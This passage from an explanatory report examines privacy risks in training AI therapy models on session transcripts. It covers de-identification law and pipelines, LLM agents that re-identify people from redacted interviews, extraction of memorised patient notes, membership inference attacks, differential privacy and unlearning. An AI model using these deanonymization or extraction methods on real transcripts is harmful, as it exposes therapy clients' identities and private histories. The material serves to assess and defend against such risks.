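| Colorado | No rule on training; the therapist needs new consent if the purpose of the AI recording materially changes | 12 August 2026 |
| EU: GDPR | Only if the developer can't reasonably identify anyone, or has explicit consent or a research basis in law | 25 May 2018 |
| EU: Health Data Space | Yes, with a permit and in a secure environment, unless the client has opted out | 26 March 2029 for most data |
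| UK | Probably, if it is truly anonymous; otherwise confidentiality and data protection law both apply | Already applies; data law amended 5 February 2026 |

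## Can a session transcript be made anonymous?

Most of these legal answers depend on whether a transcript still identifies the client, which it can do even without her name. Therapy sessions are full of quasi-identifiers, which are details, such as an unusual job or a brother's death, that help to single a person out when combined with others. A transcript can meet the US legal standard for de-identification even though a neighbour, or a language model with web search, could work out who the client is.

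### HIPAA's two methods

Under Safe Harbor, a provider or its vendor removes eighteen kinds of identifier belonging to the client, her relatives, her employer or her household. These include names, places smaller than a state, dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89. The provider or vendor must also remove phone and fax numbers; email, web and IP addresses; social security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers; fingerprints, voice prints and full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code.

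Safe Harbor also requires the provider to have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining details could identify the client. HHS interprets this narrowly, as "clear and direct knowledge". A provider would not meet this requirement if it knew that a record described the patient as a former president of the state university, or if the recipient had said it could work out who the patients were. Knowing about research on re-identification, including the studies in this section, doesn't count as actual knowledge.

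The list is poorly suited to therapy transcripts. It covers the names of relatives and household members, but not the name of a friend, or of a lover who lives elsewhere, unless the provider knows that the name would identify the client. The transcript can also keep the therapist's name, the client's state, her exact age if she is under 90, and usually her occupation.

The same rules apply to free text as to database fields, and HHS says providers must remove an identifier wherever it appears "if it is recognizable as an identifier". If a note describes the patient as the executive vice president of the state university, the provider must remove that description. But "Newark, NJ" can stay if it appears alone in the intake notes and nobody can tell whether it is the patient's address or where she crashed her car. HHS warns that narratives about a patient's history and lifestyle can readily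 identify someone, but whether a provider must remove them depends on the actual knowledge test.

Under the other method, Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical experience must find and document that there is only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify anyone by combining the record with other reasonably available information. HHS doesn't require a particular degree or set a numerical threshold for "very small".

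An expert might use a measure called k-anonymity, which means that every record matches at least k people on the details a recipient could look up. It works well for a table of ages, sexes and ZIP codes, but is much harder to apply to a transcript, because almost every hour of conversation is unique and the expert has to guess which details somebody could look up. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because technology changes. In 2026 an expert ought to assume that any recipient has a language model with web search, which makes relying on an expert the more demanding of the two methods.

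### How a masking pipeline works

Companies and researchers usually de-identify transcripts with software that finds and masks identifiers. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) describes such a pipeline for real therapy recordings. The team transcribed the audio on its own machines with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, then masked the text with Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, and used only the masked version from then on.

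Sessions are transcribed before they are masked, so transcription errors carry over into masking. In 2020, *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy* reported that a system got 25% of words wrong overall and 34% in sentences about harm. Software has since improved a lot. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025) checked 2,000 words from therapy sessions and found 99% accuracy for Whisper and 97% for the captions in Webex, a video-call service. But even at 99% accuracy, a 6,000-word session has about 60 errors, and masking software may not recognise a misheard surname as a name.

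The next step is to detect identifying details. Software can match patterns such as phone numbers, look words up in lists of names and places, or use a trained model to identify names from context. Trained models can do badly on text unlike their training data. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites one that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, where dictionary tools found 97%. Conversation is even less familiar to these models, because most work on de-identification has used written documents. *DialogPII* (2026) provides synthetic dialogues in eleven languages, including group therapy sessions, to help fill that gap.

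The software then replaces what it found. *Testing the Utility* used tags such as [HUSBAND] and [HOMETOWN], which are better than a black bar because they preserve the relationship. A chatbot trained on such text may say "[HUSBAND]" to its users, so realistic false names are probably better for fine-tuning. They have to be consistent, or the client's sister will seem to be several different people.

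The last step, a human check, is the most likely to suffer as collections grow. Researchers could read all 77 sessions in *Testing the Utility*, but the Eleos collection runs to about 17,000 hours. A reviewer who read twice as fast as people talk would need more than four years of full-time work to finish it. Reviewers also miss things. According to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), both the software and the human-labelled answer keys used to grade it miss some identifiers, so published accuracy figures may be too high.

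SimplePractice illustrates its masking with a passage containing a name, a date, a street address, a phone number and an email address, which are the identifiers that software finds most easily. Mandal and colleagues point out that therapy conversations often reveal private information indirectly, which simple name-finding tools miss. Language models may help. In *Evaluating LLMs' Potential to Identify Rare Patient Identifiers in Patient Health Records*, Falis, Gruber and colleagues had a language model flag rare details that could identify a patient, and it found some real risks along with many false alarms.

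### How many people fit one masked excerpt?

Suppose a client tells her therapist, "I'm a vet in Millbrook. There's four thousand people, and they all knew Danny had died before I did." The software changes this to "I'm a vet in [TOWN]. There's four thousand people, and they all knew [BROTHER] had died before I did." The file also gives her state and the year. The excerpt passes Safe Harbor because the vendor has never heard of her and none of the remaining details are on the list of identifiers, unless somebody argues that their combination is a unique characteristic.

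To estimate how many people fit this description, multiply the number of adults in the country by the share who match each detail. The shares here are round guesses, not official statistics. Take 270 million US adults, of whom one in 3,000 is a vet, one in 50 lives in a town of about that size, one in 100 lost a brother that year, and one in 50 lives in her state:

270,000,000 × 1/3,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.36

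On these figures, about 0.36 other people would fit the excerpt on average. If matches occur at random, there is roughly a 70% chance that nobody else fits it (e^−0.36).

The multiplication assumes that the details are independent, which is probably false. Vets, for example, are probably more likely than other people to live in small towns. If they are three times as likely to live in a town like hers, the expected number of other matches rises to 1.08 and the chance that she is the only match falls to about 34%. Even then, one remark from one session puts her on a very short list.

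A little more detail can make people much easier to identify. According to HHS, year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code together single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half.

Even if the vet is the only match, identifying her takes a source that contains names and a way to connect it to the transcript. The source might be a professional register or an obituary. Anyone from her town would need no source. For strangers, the main protection used to be that such a search took hours of skilled work for each transcript.

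### What language models can do with an interview

Redacting some details from a transcript no longer reliably hides who was speaking. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out the 24 of 125 interviews with scientists that mentioned a publication. A language model with web search then searched for each publication. Li checked the strongest matches by hand and accepted six. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

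Matching a transcript to a paper with several authors only narrows the search for the participant, but some of the six matched works were theses, which have a single author. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Their system proposed names for eleven, and refused or gave up on the rest. The team judged nine of the names correct and two wrong. The researchers in neither study could be sure of their matches, because the dataset contains no names to check them against.

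Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, got round this by creating interviews with subjects whose identities they already knew. They took 822 people who had identified themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, collected facts about them from web pages they had linked to, and had a language model write an interview with each about using AI at work. Names and other direct identifiers were removed. Human judges who saw these interviews mixed with real ones correctly told the two apart 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

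The five best of fifteen systems named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Three models with freely downloadable weights named 15% to 28% without web search, using what they had learned in training. Six of the stronger systems were correct 89% to 97% of the time when they marked a guess as high or very high confidence. Someone working through thousands of transcripts could therefore ignore the low-confidence guesses and keep the rest.

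Wen and Li then tested masking on 143 interviews in which at least one of twelve systems had already named the right person. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because little remained that looked like a name. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one system still named the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. That figure applies only to interviews that were already identifiable, but it suggests that masking alone is not enough. The systems identified people from ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a length of time.

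Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested a weaker kind of exposure. They collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people stated details such as their age or religion, and had a model infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. The model's F1 scores, which combine how often its labels were right with the share of true cases it found, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

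Inferring someone's country doesn't identify them, but it narrows down who they could be. The country result may overstate the model's ability, because some place names may have remained in the messages. The paper's introduction describes removing named places and people, but its methods section describes only dropping the messages with self-descriptions. The model's errors followed stereotypes. It misclassified half the women as men and didn't put anyone aged 45 or over in the right age group.

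### How far this applies to therapy

Nobody appears to have published a re-identification test on real therapy transcripts. The closest clinical work is about hospital notes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that Safe Harbor suits tables of categories but ignores how ordinary details in a note correlate with identity.

Success rates would probably be lower with therapy clients. Everyone in *AGENTDOXX* had put their name and work on the public internet, and the interviews were about that work. A client who talks about her mother for an hour reveals much less that a search engine could find. Even in *AGENTDOXX*, a system on average confidently named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, presumably because universities publish what professors do and many actors share the same credits. Among the real Anthropic interviews, Wen and Li found matches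 for only 43 of 1,250, or 3.4%. They kept a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs, so the matches are consistent but not certain to be correct.

Other differences make therapy transcripts harder to anonymize. The subject of an *AGENTDOXX* interview says about 800 words. An average Eleos recording has nearly 6,000 words from both speakers, and the clients in *Testing the Utility* had between six and sixteen sessions each. In *AGENTDOXX*, nearly half of the identifying facts came out in the first answer, where people described their jobs. In therapy, such facts probably come out in the intake session. A developer could leave that session out, but would lose the examples of how a therapist begins with a new client.

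The person a client most needs to hide from may recognise them without a web search. *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them* (Gowie, Tsakalaki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 sources on sharing interviews and found repeated concern about insiders, who can recognise someone from a turn of phrase that means nothing to the researcher. A client's ex-husband is an insider, and so is an engineer who comes from the same town.

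Wrong matches would also do harm. In *AGENTDOXX*, a system sometimes retrieved the right name in its search results but gave a different answer, and in 81.6% of those cases it named a specific wrong person. The same error with a therapy transcript would attribute someone else's affair or suicide attempt to a stranger.

The rate for therapy may be higher or lower than 3.4%. At 3.4%, a collection covering 10,000 clients would expose 340 of them, and an expert could hardly call that risk "very small".

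### What stronger defences cost

An editor can go beyond masking by deleting a quasi-identifier, blurring it or replacing it with something false. The vet could become someone with a job, someone who works with animals, or a dentist. All three changes make her harder to find. But suppose she is struggling because she puts animals down every week and couldn't be with her brother when he died, and the therapist's best reply is about that. If she becomes a dentist, the reply makes no sense, so the editing software has to rewrite it too. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the therapist's replies, so the developer would partly be training the model on the software's writing.

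False details also protect anonymity less well than one might expect. Wen and Li replaced identifying facts with plausible false ones. This cut the systems' average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, but it blocked every system on only 44 of the 143 interviews. Some systems detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) has the best comparison of defences so far. It uses 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that a search agent had traced to a person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. In the paper's own method, AURA, a model with web search first lists the details that might identify the speaker. A second stage rewrites the text until a model can no longer infer those details, and records which passages changed. AURA then writes several replacements for only those passages and picks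 the version that leaks the least identifying information, breaking ties in favour of the one that loses the least content.

The table shows how many of the 53 speakers three attacking models could still identify, and how much content survived. The content measure counts the pairs of facts a reader could still recover, where each pair has one fact about the speaker and one about what they said.

| Defence | Speakers identified, of 53 | Content kept |
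|---|---|---|
| Presidio masking | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier method that rewrites repeatedly | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA (best version for content) | 2 to 7 | 76.1% |
| Word-by-word random replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The last row uses differential privacy, which makes random changes to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy. At its strongest setting, it protected everyone but left no readable text.

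AURA is clearly better than masking, and it runs on models small enough for a clinic to host itself, but it still loses about a quarter of the content by this measure. The interviews were about work, so the measure doesn't show whether a rewritten therapy session would keep what a therapist considers important. It also doesn't cover attackers with stronger future models, who could identify people in transcripts that a company has already sold and can't recall.

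Another risk is that incorrect edits may alter clinical facts, according to *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of de-identification by language models. In *Anonpsy*, Lim and Kim (2026) designed a system for psychiatry with this risk in mind. It converts a written case into a graph of symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and their timing, changes the patient's age and circumstances but not that structure, and writes a new case from the result.

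Lim and Kim tested *Anonpsy* on 90 published teaching cases. Five psychiatrists rated the re-identification risk of ten rewritten cases at 1.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.80 when a language model rewrote the same cases without the graph. On another ten cases, the psychiatrists found the official diagnosis consistent with the text 90% of the time for *Anonpsy*'s rewrites and 96% for the originals. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a test of ten cases could easily miss a modest loss. Rare conditions remained a problem, since two psychiatrists thought a case involving Lyme disease was recognisable from the diagnosis alone.

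*Anonpsy* is promising for case histories, but it wouldn't produce a session transcript. Its output is a summary without the therapist's turns, so it could help build a simulated client but not teach a model how to reply. A language model would have to write the dialogue if the summary were turned back into a session.

Restricting access avoids this loss because it leaves the text unchanged. A developer might work on the transcripts inside the clinic's system, under a contract that forbids re-identification and copying. HHS allows such agreements for de-identified records but doesn't require them. In the review by Gowie and colleagues, 42 sources suggested limiting who can see interviews or for what purpose, more than suggested any kind of editing. However, nobody had systematically tested which measures work. Restricted access relies on the people let in to follow the rules, and a model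 trained inside the system might still contain fragments of sessions when it is taken out.

Some sources in that review suggest asking participants which details an insider would recognise. For the vet, this would probably work better than any software, because she knows what people in her town know. The company would also have to contact her before it broke the link between her and the transcript.

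A therapy company could also settle much of the uncertainty about real sessions, because it knows who its clients are. With their consent and an ethics board's approval, it could mask a few hundred transcripts, have a search agent try to identify the clients, and count how many it names correctly. The company would need to be careful with the searches, since each query would send details of somebody's therapy to a search engine.

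## Can a trained model repeat what was said in a session?

Language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it later, so releasing a model trained on transcripts can expose a client even if the developer keeps the transcripts private. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), a critique of AI therapists, argues that an effective AI therapist may need training on real sessions, and that memorisation makes this a serious risk even without names and birth dates.

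Some models trained on medical records have leaked almost nothing, while others have leaked long passages of a patient's notes. Nobody appears to have published a test on real therapy sessions, so the evidence comes from medical records, medical chats, news articles and one set of synthetic counselling dialogues.

### Why rare text sticks

A model can learn to predict "How was your week?" from how therapists generally talk. But general patterns aren't enough to predict a sentence as specific as "they all knew Danny had died before I did", so the model can only make that sentence likely by storing something close to it.

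*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) gives the usual test. A passage is extractable if a model that always picks the most likely next token reproduces it exactly when given the words that came just before it in the training data.

Models memorize text more easily when it is repeated in the training data, and clients return to the same story for months. Fine-tuning adds to the repetition because it goes over a small dataset several times, whereas pretraining mostly goes over a vast one once. Larger models also memorize more. Mandal and colleagues add that small mental health datasets contain a higher share of rare records, the kind models leak most.

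Supervised fine-tuning offers some protection because the model isn't trained to predict the client's turns. But therapists repeat what clients tell them ("So Danny had died before you heard"), and the model learns to reproduce those lines. Further pretraining on whole transcripts doesn't offer this protection, and neither does fine-tuning on files with swapped speaker labels.

### What clinical models have given away

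Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to diagnose patients from 10,000 hospital records. When they gave it 50 tokens of a record, 2.3% of its outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from that record. With 500 tokens, the figure was 28.2%, but it was already 7.2% before fine-tuning, so not all of these matches came from memorization.

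The records still had their identifiers, and the model reproduced 3,192 of those identifiers, including 901 names. The team then read 200 outputs that overlapped with the originals and found 98 sensitive details outside the standard identifiers, such as family relationships and histories of substance use. Masking software would have missed many of these details.

Stopping training early helps only a little. In a second model, diagnostic accuracy peaked after seven passes through the data, when the 30-token rate had already reached 7.5%. By the tenth pass, the rate was 11.6% and accuracy had fallen.

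The most worrying result comes from Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They further pretrained a nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 family-practice notes, then prompted it with details an appointment reminder might show, such as the patient's name, birth date, last visit, doctor and clinic. In 95.9% of cases, the model's text included passages copied from that patient's notes, drawn from an average of 2.81 visits.

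The model's outputs also revealed diagnoses. They separated patients with bipolar disorder from those without it with an AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.68 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.58 for depression, perhaps because almost half the patients had depression. Across six conditions, the average AUC was 0.22 higher than for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so age and sex alone did not explain the results. The outputs did no better than chance when the prompt contained only facts such as age, occupation and marital status.

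About 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as lists of normal findings. Therapy sessions contain little of that, so the same amount of copying would reveal more. But Ronaghi and colleagues used identifiable notes, and their prompt should mostly fail on a model trained on transcripts without names or dates. An ex-husband could still prompt such a model with the parts of the story he knows, though no one has tested whether that would work.

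Other audits found much less memorisation. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) could not reliably reconstruct individual patients from a model trained on health records, and found only a weak trace of random labels that the researchers had planted. Planted text like this, called a canary, is a good test because a model can't guess it. Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, planted 25 canaries in doctor–patient dialogues and extracted none, even from the models trained without privacy protection.

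### Was she in the data?

An attacker may be able to learn something private about a client without getting the model to repeat any of a session. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training set, usually because the model assigns it a higher probability than it would if it hadn't been trained on it. This hardly matters for a collection of news articles, but membership in a therapy dataset shows that someone was in therapy, and if the sessions all came from an addiction clinic, it also shows that they were treated for addiction.

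*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes the strongest recent attack. It uses only the words the fine-tuned model fails to predict, and checks whether that model still gives them a higher probability than the original model did. In a test on news articles, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of texts that weren't used in training, the attack identified 99.0% of the training texts when all of Llama-2's parameters were fine-tuned. It identified 17.6% when the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

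Even with a 1% false alarm rate, many of the people an attack flags will not be clients if few of those tested are. Suppose someone tests 1,000 people, ten of whom are clients in the training data. The attack would wrongly flag about ten of the others. If the model was fully fine-tuned, the attack would also flag all ten clients, so about half of the people flagged would be clients. If the model was trained with LoRA, the attack would find only about two clients, and about 85% of the people flagged would be false alarms.

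Results on medical text vary a lot. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), one attack on one small Llama model caught 41.2% of the records in one medical dataset and 2.4% in another, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), Nemecek, Yun and colleagues attacked a clinical question-answering model and caught 1.5%, barely above chance. Their attack worked just as well with a paraphrase of the record as with its exact words.

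These attacks need an exact or close copy of the text and the probabilities the model gives to each word. Outsiders can get those probabilities if a company publishes its model, but not if it offers only a chat window. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that uses other samples of a person's writing, instead of the training text, to tell whether a model was fine-tuned on their data. It worked best on people who wrote unusually and people who had contributed a lot of text. Clients in message therapy leave months of writing, and a client's ex-husband probably has plenty of her emails to use as samples.

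### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of training:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, which includes random noise. D is the full set of sessions, D′ is the same set without one client's sessions, and S is any set of models that training might produce. The probability that the trained model reveals what an attacker is looking for is at most e^ε times what it would be without that client's sessions, plus δ, a small allowance that Bhujel set at one in 100,000. The same bound must hold with D and D′ swapped.

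A smaller ε is a stronger promise. The table leaves out δ and shows the worst case that each value allows.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in likelihood (e^ε) | 2.7 times | 2,981 times |
| An attacker who was 1% sure she was a client can become | 2.7% sure | 96.8% sure |
| An attacker who was 50% sure can become | 73.1% sure | 99.97% sure |
| Clients caught at a 1% false alarm rate | at most 2.7% | at most 99.97% |

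The formal privacy guarantee at ε = 8 is very weak. Real attacks usually reveal much less than the guarantee allows, but a client who relies on that is assuming that attacks won't improve.

The promise also depends on what D′ leaves out, which should be all of one client's data. Many developers leave out only one training example, and Bhujel's guarantee works this way. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that people who contribute more records then get weaker protection. In the worst case the ε values add up, so a client with 44 sessions, the average in the Alexander Street data, and ε = 1 for each session has ε = 44 overall, and e^44 is about 10^19. Leaving out single utterances would give even weaker protection, since removing one mention of Danny leaves all the others.

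### Training with noise

Developers usually get this guarantee by changing how the model learns from each batch of examples. For every example, ordinary training computes a gradient, the adjustment to the parameters that would make the recorded words more likely. The private version shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds random noise to the total and divides by the batch size B:

g̃ = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

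If C is 1, an ordinary exchange with a gradient of length 0.6 is unchanged, while the vet's story, with a gradient of length 5, is shortened to 1. The noise is scaled to C, so it can hide a contribution of that size. Patterns that many sessions share add up across batches and remain despite the noise. Software tracks the total ε over all the steps. To protect each client's data as a whole, the developer combines that client's examples into one gradient before shortening it.

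Differentially private training is meant to keep a model from learning something only one client said. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly it suppresses rare facts. The researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass to be learned, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them.

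Differential privacy also makes a model learn fewer useful facts, and the model fills the gaps with false ones. When the team fine-tuned a larger model on Wikipedia articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The last figure is slightly below the 32.9% it scored before fine-tuning.

Bhujel found a similar loss in medical dialogue. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on biomedical questions from 55.4% to 64.2%. Models fine-tuned with privacy noise, at ε between 1 and 7, scored 53.4% to 55.4%, which erased the gain, and they answered "yes" to nearly every question. Yet their replies to patients resembled the doctors' about as closely as the ordinary model's did, and a panel of language models rated the replies at ε = 7 slightly higher for empathy. Supportive conversation depends more on manner, which recurs in every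 session, than on rare facts, so a therapy chatbot might lose less than a medical one. Therapists would need to judge whether it does, and they have not yet done so.

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models*, Xue, Tu and colleagues (2026) report the only measurement on counselling text, and it is discouraging. They trained a model on synthetic counselling dialogues spread across simulated sites and added noise to each site's updates. The best-performing membership attack had an AUC of 0.737 without noise and 0.725 at ε = 1, so the noise brought almost no improvement. The published noise formula covers one round of updates, and training normally ran for 100, so the guarantee for the whole run may be much weaker than ε = 1.

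### Does a paraphrase remove the risk?

A developer might have a language model rewrite the sessions and train the chatbot only on the rewritten versions. There are two ways to do this, and one protects the client much better than the other.

The simpler method, used for Psych8k and MentalChat16K, is to paraphrase each session. The paraphrase still describes one client's story, and a chatbot can memorise it as easily as the original. In the interview tests described earlier, many speakers were still identifiable after a single rewrite. Paraphrasing by hand also worked poorly in *Beyond PII* (2025), where it was the main method participants used when rewriting text to hide personal traits. Leaving details out or making them vaguer worked better.

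The other way is to fine-tune a model on many sessions and have it write new ones. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested this with movie reviews and news articles. They planted records in the training data, then tried to work out from the synthetic text alone which ones the model had seen. The AUC was 0.71 for reviews and 0.66 for news, so the synthetic text leaked information about the training data. It leaked less than the model itself did, and a record had to appear eight times as often to be equally exposed. The records that left the clearest traces began in an ordinary way and ended in an unusual one, as many therapy sessions do.

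Training the writing model with differential privacy closes this gap in principle, because the same guarantee covers everything the model writes. Adding the noise to each text separately works badly. In *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026), a system that did this rewrote mental health posts from Reddit, and a coherence score fell from 0.393 to 0.184 even at ε = 250, a value that provides practically no formal privacy guarantee.

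### Taking one client out again

If a client withdraws her consent after a model has been trained on her transcript, deleting the transcript doesn't change the model. Further training on other material doesn't reliably remove any passages it memorized, either. Li and colleagues compared the passages a medical model could reproduce before and after fine-tuning on a new task, and found an overlap of up to 87%.

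The dependable way to remove a client's sessions from a model is to retrain it without them. Retraining a large pretrained model is very expensive, but repeating only the fine-tuning is much cheaper. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned and tested each of their models in under an hour on a single graphics processor, using 10,000 texts of 128 tokens. Ten thousand full therapy sessions contain roughly sixty times as much text, so retraining might take a few days. A company could collect withdrawals and retrain every few months if it kept a record of which transcripts came from which client.

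Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model until it no longer produces the unwanted information. It often looks successful because the tests are easy. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model may pass ordinary questions about the deleted material and still reveal it when someone rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found that how much a model had forgotten varied substantially with the language of the question. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists guarantees of forgetting among the unsolved problems. A company that tells a client it has "unlearned" her sessions therefore cannot fully verify that claim.

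Differential privacy makes it less urgent to retrain a model when a client withdraws her transcripts. If the privacy guarantee covers all of a client's transcripts together, with ε near 1, the model is already close to one trained without them. However, differential privacy has to be in place before training starts. If a company has published a model trained without it, other people have copies, and retraining the company's own version doesn't change those copies.

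## How much do therapists differ in their results?

A developer training a model on therapy transcripts has to decide which therapists it should imitate. Researchers measure how much therapists differ with the therapist effect, the share of the variation in client outcomes that is associated with which therapist a client saw. In large studies it is usually around 5%. That is enough for the best therapists' clients to do noticeably better, but identifying those therapists requires outcome scores from dozens of each therapist's clients.

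### Calculating the therapist effect

One therapist's clients may improve more than another's because she is a better therapist, because they had milder problems to begin with, or by luck. A multilevel model tries to separate these explanations. It treats clients as grouped within therapists and splits each client's improvement into parts:

improvementᵢⱼ = β₀ + case mixᵢⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Client i sees therapist j. β₀ is the improvement a typical client makes with an average therapist, and the case-mix terms adjust for how clients differed at the start. The therapist's own contribution is uⱼ, which is positive if her clients do better than the model would otherwise predict. Everything else that affected one client's score, from a new job to a bad night's sleep before the questionnaire, goes into eᵢⱼ. The model estimates how much u varies between therapists (a variance called τ²) and how much e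 varies between clients of the same therapist (σ²). Then:

therapist effect = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, fitted this model to 4,034 clients of 61 therapists in one English city's National Health Service. The clients all scored in the depressed range at the start and had between two and twenty sessions of CBT or counselling. The outcome was the fall in their PHQ-9 score from the first session to the last. The variance was 2.117 between therapists and 34.641 between clients of the same therapist:

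2.117 / (2.117 + 34.641) = 0.058, or 5.8%

In PHQ-9 points (the square roots of these variances), therapists typically differed from the average therapist by about 1.5, and clients from their own therapist's average by about 5.9.

For 43 of the 61 therapists, the margin of error was too wide to tell them apart from an average therapist. Ten were reliably below average and eight reliably above. Saxon and colleagues counted clients as recovered if their score fell by more than measurement error could explain and ended below 10. By that standard, the ten weakest therapists had an average recovery rate of 25.6% and the eight strongest 63.7%. Some of that gap is luck, because the study sorted therapists by their results and then compared the groups on those same results. But with about 66 clients per therapist, luck probably explains only a small part of it.

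The choice of therapist mattered more in longer courses of therapy. The therapist effect was an estimated 2% for clients who had two sessions and around 40% for those who had twenty, although few clients stayed that long. Long courses also influence a fine-tuned model the most. The type of therapy mattered little. Counselling clients improved by 0.8 points less than CBT clients, but this difference was no longer significant once the statistical model allowed the effects of session numbers and dropping out to vary between therapists.

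### Estimates from zero to 29%

Johns, Barkham and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review of therapist effects*, trace how estimates of the average therapist effect fell. The average was 8.6% in a 1991 meta-analysis. In 2013, Baldwin and Imel reviewed 46 studies and found an average of about 5%, with 3% in trials and 7% in ordinary practice. Johns and colleagues also found an average of 5% in 20 later studies, but the individual estimates ranged from 0.2% to 29%. They thought the studies differed too much for a proper meta-analysis.

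Small samples explain some of the extreme estimates. The 29% came from a trial with pregnant women who used drugs, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out one of the ten therapists. Effects tended to be smaller in those of the 20 studies that had more therapists. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* gives a more recent high estimate, 17% for depression scores, with an interval from 7% to 36%.

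How much therapists differ also depends on the clients and the treatment. Johns and colleagues found that therapists accounted for an average of about 3% of the variation in outcomes in university counselling centres and at least 12% in specialist services, though only two small studies covered specialist services. Training therapists closely in one method may reduce the differences. Ehlers, Grey and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care*, found no therapist effect on symptoms when 34 therapists treated 330 clients with the same cognitive therapy under weekly group supervision. In the trial described in *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites*, therapists accounted for 0.8% of the variation in how many sessions clients attended, and results for the main outcome were similar.

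Researchers can get different answers even from the same data. *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions* (Ali, Littlewood and colleagues, 2014) describes how two teams reanalysed a well-known US depression trial. One team compared clients' scores before and after therapy and found a therapist effect of about 8%. The other used the scores from every session, which adds a third level to the model, and found little or no effect. The paper's own study of 38 therapists offering brief help, such as guided self-help, found effects between 0% and 1.3%.

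The newest pooled estimate is close to the old average. *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy* (Coyne, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) combined client records from five depression trials in which the same therapists delivered both CBT and psychodynamic therapy. Across 30 therapists and 492 clients, the therapist effect was 4.8%. Sixteen therapists did about equally well with both methods, and the other 14 (47%) did at least slightly better with one. A therapist whose CBT sessions are worth copying may therefore be a worse model for psychodynamic work. Each therapist had only about a dozen clients per method, so the estimates of these individual strengths are rough.

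In a Dutch trial, therapists' results differed more in a flexible psychodynamic therapy than in CBT delivered from a detailed manual. Mehta, Constantino and colleagues (2024) analysed 254 clients from the trial in *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression*. When clinicians rated the clients' depression, differences between therapists explained 16% of the variance in outcomes for psychodynamic therapy and 2% for CBT. When clients rated their own depression, the figures were 16% and 6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

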